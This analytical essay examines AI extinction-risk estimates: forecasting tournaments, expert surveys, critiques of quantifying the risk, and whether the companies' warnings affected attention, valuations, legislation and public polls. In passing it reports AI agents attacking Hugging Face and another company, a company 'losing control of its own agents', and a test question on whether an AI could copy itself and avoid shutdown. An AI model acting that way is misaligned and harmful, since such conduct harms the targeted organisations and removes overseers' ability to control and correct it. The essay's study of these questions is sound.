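AI researchers understand the technology, but few of them have a record of predicting world events. Superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, have such a record, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or two.

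From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers. Rose Hadshar described the tournament in a post written with the institute. Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 per cent. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. Those who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. RAND's team later made similar arguments.

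In "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", the Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why such people disagree. It selected 22 people from the concerned and sceptical camps, so the gap was wide from the start. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

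The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by about one. Most of the disagreement therefore came from something more fundamental than different short-term forecasts.

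The two groups agreed much more when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics then gave a 30 per cent chance of this, and the concerned group gave 40. The sceptics therefore saw a serious long-term risk from AI, but they expected the world to change more slowly and wanted stronger evidence before they would accept that an unprecedented disaster was likely within a lifetime.

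### Why the headline figures can't be compared

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers it gathered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, not how likely it was to cause extinction. The table gives the median expert's answers.

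| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could truthfully report that experts put the risk at less than one in a thousand, or at one in ten. To get a single figure for 2100, we would also need to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is. If progress could only be slow or rapid, and had a one in five chance of being rapid, the overall risk would be 3.6 per cent.

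Estimates of the chance of extinction often depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat the figures. Suppose two researchers both think a superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, but one is 90 per cent sure that somebody will build it this century and the other thinks the chance is 5 per cent. Their overall estimates are 18 per cent and 1 per cent, so they seem to disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, though they disagree only about whether it will be built. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 per cent, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. He could say this and still expect humanity to survive if he thought governments would probably act.

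The time period matters as much. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, until about 2036. The bullet points above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner, although the article itself gives the correct period. The interview that people quote gives no date for Irving's coin-toss estimate.

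It is also hard to convert a risk estimate for one period into an estimate for another. If the risk is 10 per cent in each decade, it adds up to about 54 per cent by 2100. But if nearly all the danger comes in the few years after the first superintelligence, and those years fall within the coming decade, the figure for 2100 would be barely above 10 per cent. To compare Hubinger's estimate with those of the specialists of 2022, a reader needs to know which of these he has in mind.

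AI Impacts' question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 9 per cent chance that machines rule the survivors would answer 10 per cent, and so would someone who reversed the two figures. As Portfolio warns its readers, the survey's median therefore can't be reported as a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asks what could possibly be similarly bad. Researchers in this field would point to other existential catastrophes, but they disagree about what would count.

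The 2022 tournament used a stricter definition of extinction, but it still included outcomes in which up to 4,999 people survived. Vermeer of RAND would count some of those outcomes as survival.

Experts give higher probabilities for large disasters than for extinction. In the tournament, the AI specialists gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, four times their figure for extinction. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT answered in three anonymous rounds. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that they gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI that develops dangerous capabilities. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion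 in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A million people is about one in 8,300 of those alive, and an event could meet this definition without killing anyone.

In some surveys, researchers rate how plausible a risk is instead of giving a probability. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could choose either answer, or reject both because five years is too soon.

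### The case against giving a number

Better definitions would make the figures easier to compare, but the figures could still all be wrong. Hinton said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" when he defended Hubinger's 10 per cent, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a careful case against using such figures in 2024 and again in September 2026. They question what could justify a probability of extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because it has records of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and superintelligence doesn't have one. Past inventions didn't think for themselves, and species that went extinct hadn't built their own successors, so nobody can say which of these cases to count as similar.

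A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of records. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike, although no human has ever seen one, because they understand orbits and can count craters. Nobody has a tested theory for calculating, from how developers train an AI, the probability that it kills everyone. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster may look like such a theory, but each of those probabilities is itself a guess.

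That leaves personal judgment, which we might trust if the person had been right about similar events before. Superforecasters have impressive records on elections and wars, which are common enough to score, but nobody can build such a record on extinction. Even if we could watch 100 separate civilizations build superintelligence, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying out, there would be a 37 per cent chance that all of them survived. An observer would then have trouble telling a forecaster who had said 1 per cent from one who had said 0.1 per cent, and we have only one civilization to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers, because citizens are entitled to reasons they can examine.

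Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo thinks the percentages reflect Silicon Valley's taste for enormous possibilities. Investors there fund ten small companies that all promise absurd profits, because one of them might succeed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't turn into religious arguments.

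None of these critics has shown that the risk is low. If there is no sound way to arrive at 10 per cent, the same is true of 0.38 per cent and of Kaplan's comparison with hostile aliens. Kantrowitz and Marshall seem to accept this, since neither dismisses the danger.

### Deciding without a number

People who defend the estimates reply that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to decide. A government that allows companies to build superintelligence is acting as if the risk were tolerable, even if no official has estimated it.

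Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction but do as much harm as a million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, the precaution is worth taking if the risk is above about 1 in 4,150. Someone who rejects it must believe either that the risk is smaller than that or that the precaution wouldn't work. Stating the belief as a number at least lets other people see it and argue with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should prefer measures that make sense whatever the risk is. Better pandemic surveillance, for example, would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. This approach works well for inexpensive measures with other benefits, but it doesn't help much with an international ban on superintelligence, which would be very valuable if the risk is 20 per cent and probably a serious mistake if it is one in a million. Deciding whether to adopt a ban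 requires some view about which figure is closer to the truth.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", also objects to treating "speculative" risks as a separate category. What counts as speculative changes over time. In 2025 it would have been speculative to say that hundreds of AI agents might organize an attack on another company, but this had happened a year later.

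Another reply is that the people least worried about AI have also underestimated its progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people also moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. Good forecasts should be revised in both directions about equally often.

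This is a reason to trust the low estimates less, but it can't explain the whole gap. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38 per cent by assuming an even chance of superintelligence by 2100. If she became certain it was coming, her estimate would only double to 0.76 per cent, still about a quarter of the specialists' figure. To raise it further, she would have to change her mind about what a superintelligence would do, and a mathematics competition is weak evidence of that. Rapid progress might also raise the chance that a superintelligence would cause extinction, since it leaves less time to prepare. The panel's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high if progress is rapid.

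The panel also answers questions whose answers will be known soon, which should gradually show whose judgment deserves more trust. In 2026 its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count as restricting a first release, because the models were already out.

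## What the warnings have done to attention, money and law

Anyone can check parts of the claim that the warnings are hype without knowing how likely extinction is. If the critics are right, talk of extinction should make people or governments care less about present harms, bring AI companies money, or help those companies get the laws they want.

### Attention to present harms

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of extinction distract individual readers from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read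 none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
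|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines increased people's worry about a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and did not make them think AI was less capable of doing harm now. In the first study, participants' rating of AI's capacity to do harm now also rose. Participants in the third study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

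In one result from the second study, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual statistical test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. The published figures for the third study imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible among Americans, but it is probably smaller than the one in the second study.

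The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. But the experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, while the critics blame years of coverage. The participants were also members of the public, who can rate both dangers highly, whereas Calo's argument about scarce money and attention applies mainly to institutions such as legislatures and newspapers.

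The evidence about institutions is thinner. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that in 2023 extinction came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech by the president of the European Commission, before Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The journal Nature objected in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". But this attention from governments doesn't show that extinction displaced other concerns. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety tests of the most powerful models and also told agencies to tackle discrimination by algorithms in housing and criminal justice. One order can't settle whether other concerns were displaced, but it shows that a government could address both kinds of risk.

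Some researchers think official agendas have neglected present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots like people, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Some experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also worried that stories about superintelligence distract from pressing issues. One suggested that the thought experiments in Bostrom's work make the danger easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. This explains how distraction could happen, but it is an opinion. A better test would be to count hearings, grants and news reports about present harms, such as wrongful arrests, before and after May 2023.

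### Revenue and the stock market

The companies that warn about extinction have grown rich. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. It raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private buyers such as Google and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which calls the IPO the biggest in history. The seven founders' remaining stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

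The next table lists some of Anthropic's valuations beside warnings from its staff. The earlier valuations come from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) and the later ones from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

| Date | Warning at about that time | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | $183 billion |
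| November 2025 | Amodei mentions "losing control of the model" on television | About $350 billion |
| Early October 2026 | Coxon and Hubinger had written about extinction a month before | Up to $2 trillion, as prospective buyers estimated |
| Late October 2026 | The prospectus mentions existential risks | $1.4 to $1.5 trillion, after a company briefing on its finances |
| After November 5, 2026 | None | $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, after a fall in technology shares |
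| November 19, 2026 | None | $1.3 trillion at the close, or $1.8 trillion counting shares the company has yet to issue |

Warnings and valuations both rose over the year, but something else could have caused both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about the first wave of investment. ChatGPT made investors more interested in AI and the public more worried about where it was heading. Later models could have had the same effect. Investment may even have led to the warnings, since it pays for the stronger models that frighten the companies' staff.

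The timing gives little support to the idea that fear drove sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. These figures imply roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so revenue had more than doubled months before Coxon resigned. Only the last three weeks of the third quarter came after his post. The reports credit much of the growth to Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and customers can check whether the tool works without reading any warnings.

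The movements in the autumn also have ordinary explanations. Buyers' estimates fell after they saw Anthropic's accounts and again when the market dropped. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever joins the index they track, so statements by Amodei or Hubinger wouldn't affect their purchases. An analyst quoted in the same report thought some investors didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. This fear of missing out is close to Bender and Hanna's account of hype, but it came from the scarcity of such shares and didn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction.

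Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars too, although Huang calls talk of extinction nonsense, so a company in this business can evidently prosper without warnings. The warnings could still have raised Anthropic's valuation, but testing this would require comparing investors who had heard them with similar investors who hadn't. Without that comparison, the marketing version of the charge is untested. The companies' growth, which critics often cite as proof, would look much the same if the warnings had had no effect.

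### What caution has cost

Defenders of the companies can point to money the companies have given up. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's spending gives an idea of how expensive a pause can be. It spent about $5 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $54 million a day. A company with the same costs that left a tenth of its capacity idle for two weeks would waste about $76 million and lose time to competitors.

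These costs count against the idea that the companies only pretend to worry. But accidents and failed tests caused them, not warnings. A firm that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might also have paused after a break-in at another company. The costs would be better evidence of fear if a company had stopped profitable work before anything went wrong.

Altman gave safety as the reason OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. A year earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI might file to go public as early as the second half of 2026. The delay may have been only a small sacrifice, because OpenAI was still raising money privately. In October it was hurrying to secure private investors before Anthropic's flotation, and it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money came in. One source said its annualised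 revenue had reached $50 billion. Greg Brockman, its president, expected it to be ready for the stock market by 2027.

The companies have also had to answer for the warnings at public hearings, and the threat of subpoenas in New York suggests they didn't welcome the publicity.

Opposition to data centres could hurt the companies far more, since they need new buildings full of chips to train or run larger models. About 60 per cent of voters in an AP poll favoured limits on new data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Khaleej Times suggests that AI helped Democrats make large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, with many of the winners sceptical of data centres. But the voters in the AP poll were worried about water supplies and electricity prices, and people who live near the buildings also complain of noise. Bernie Sanders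 called for a national moratorium on construction in December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned. Most of this opposition would probably exist even if nobody had mentioned extinction, so it shouldn't be counted as harm the companies suffer because of their warnings.

### The companies' record on legislation

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have legally required AI companies to guard against some of the dangers they had warned about. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

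Altman had signed the extinction statement fifteen months earlier, yet OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should come from the national government. Anthropic first asked for weaker enforcement. After Wiener accepted several of its amendments, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, while Google and Meta objected to it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

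The companies that warned didn't act together. OpenAI opposed binding rules, another company had them softened before accepting them, and Musk wanted them passed. OpenAI's conduct supports the suspicion that a company can talk about extinction and still resist a law meant to prevent catastrophe. It fits less well with the claim that the industry issues warnings to bring about regulation.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to let companies meet the state's requirements by joining federal or European arrangements instead.

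Both companies backed California bills in 2026, so OpenAI no longer opposes every attempt by the state to regulate AI. On September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, Reuters reported that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI may have changed its mind after losing control of its own agents, or it may prefer a single national law to fifty state ones, as Kwon's letter had already suggested. Only the text of a law would show which, because a national law could add new duties or mainly prevent the states from adding theirs.

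Political donations are harder to explain away than statements. Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who favor strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. If both companies were using fear to obtain the same kind of law, they would be unlikely to fund opposing groups, although Brockman's personal donations aren't the same as OpenAI's policy.

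On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that promised internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. President Trump said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A company can sign a voluntary promise and still want mandatory rules without contradicting itself, but a president who dislikes regulation can use that promise as an excuse to do nothing more. Bode had predicted that stories of doom would free rich men from oversight. The accord didn't repeal anything, but it left the companies in charge of their own conduct while several of them were asking for limits.

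The California bills give little support to critics who suspect regulatory capture and expect new rules to hurt small rivals most. SB 1047 would have placed no duties on a start-up that spent $20 million training its own model. When Newsom vetoed it, he objected that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

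The effect could be different for a company just above the threshold. Suppose a safety plan and an audit cost $5 million regardless of the model's size. That adds 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but half a per cent to that of a $1 billion run. The largest companies can absorb the cost most easily, and they also employ more lawyers.

A coordinated slowdown would help the leading companies more, because they would keep their lead if every company had to improve its models at the same pace. Kommersant points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might break American competition law if they agreed to one themselves, so they would need the government's help. The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable here, though no government has yet imposed a slowdown that could confirm it. Whoever designs one could test the companies' sincerity by asking whether they would accept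 terms that let smaller rivals catch up.

### What the public thinks

Polls are another way to check the effect of the warnings. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that about a quarter of American voters thought extinction likely. Later that year, a headline in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that almost three-quarters of Americans were concerned about human survival. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Politico's poll, whose answers appear in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), let respondents choose among several levels of risk.

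| Source and date of the 2026 poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May 29 to June 3 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Blaze, September 13 to 15 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
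| The Pulse of NH, October 9 to 13 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

Kommersant reported the Politico result as showing that 63 per cent of Americans believe an AI apocalypse is likely, but that figure includes everyone who called the risk moderate. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is even less of a forecast, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a one per cent chance of dying, and the word "potentially" also makes it easier to agree.

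YouGov tested whether the wording of an early poll had frightened people. That poll had mentioned the proposed pause and fears of profound risks before asking about the end of humanity. YouGov asked again without this introduction and let respondents say that such an end was impossible. The results hardly changed. In the second poll, 18 per cent of American citizens were very concerned that AI would end the human race, 28 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 10 per cent called it impossible. Asking whether people are "concerned" about this outcome, rather than whether they think it "likely", may affect the results much more than the introduction did.

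Different wording also makes it hard to say whether fear has grown. In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI poses risks to humanity, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. The twelve-point gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent may not reflect a rise in fear, because a risk to humanity need not be a threat to its survival.

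Questions that pollsters repeated word for word are more useful, and the answers changed little after the warnings of September 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the four days to September 20, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a poll of 1,277 people, a change that small could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Yet 69 per cent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Either the warnings changed few minds or most people who could be alarmed already were.

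Worry about extinction hasn't displaced other worries about AI in these polls, which agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi found. A month after Coxon's resignation, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs, and 54 per cent of it increasing inequality, all well above the third who saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

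Even people who expect AI to cause extinction rarely treat it as urgent. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2 per cent of voters both thought so and named AI as one of their two most important issues. The others may think extinction is far off or that no politician can prevent it, or they may not really believe the answer they gave. The figure is awkward for critics who say that fear of extinction has taken over politics, and for MIRI, which hopes that plain warnings will make voters act.

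Politico also asked whether the warnings were hype. About half of Americans thought AI company heads sincerely believe their warnings, and 26 per cent called the warnings a marketing strategy to make the products seem more powerful or important, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. The Turkish newspaper's figure for people who chose "moderate" risk differs from the one in other outlets, so its numbers should be read with some caution.

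Belief in the executives' sincerity hasn't made the public trust them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. If the warnings were meant to present those leaders as the right people to decide the world's fate, they haven't convinced the public. But Ball's complaint was about reporters and politicians, and these polls don't show whom those groups listen to.

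A poll outside the United States asked about loss of control rather than extinction. In early November 2026, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 Russians whether fears that AI could escape human control were "rather justified or rather exaggerated". Fifty-nine per cent said justified and 31 per cent exaggerated. Older Russians were more worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 calling the fears justified, against 49 per cent of those under 30.

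Support for regulating AI is much wider than belief that it could cause human extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development". About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In the Pulse of NH report, two-thirds say the federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans.

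People are less united on how far to go. In a Politico poll, 48 per cent said AI was already good enough and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent said they should continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, because most think the country has to develop it faster than China and hope for medical discoveries. Most doubt that the companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves, which is what the White House accord calls for.
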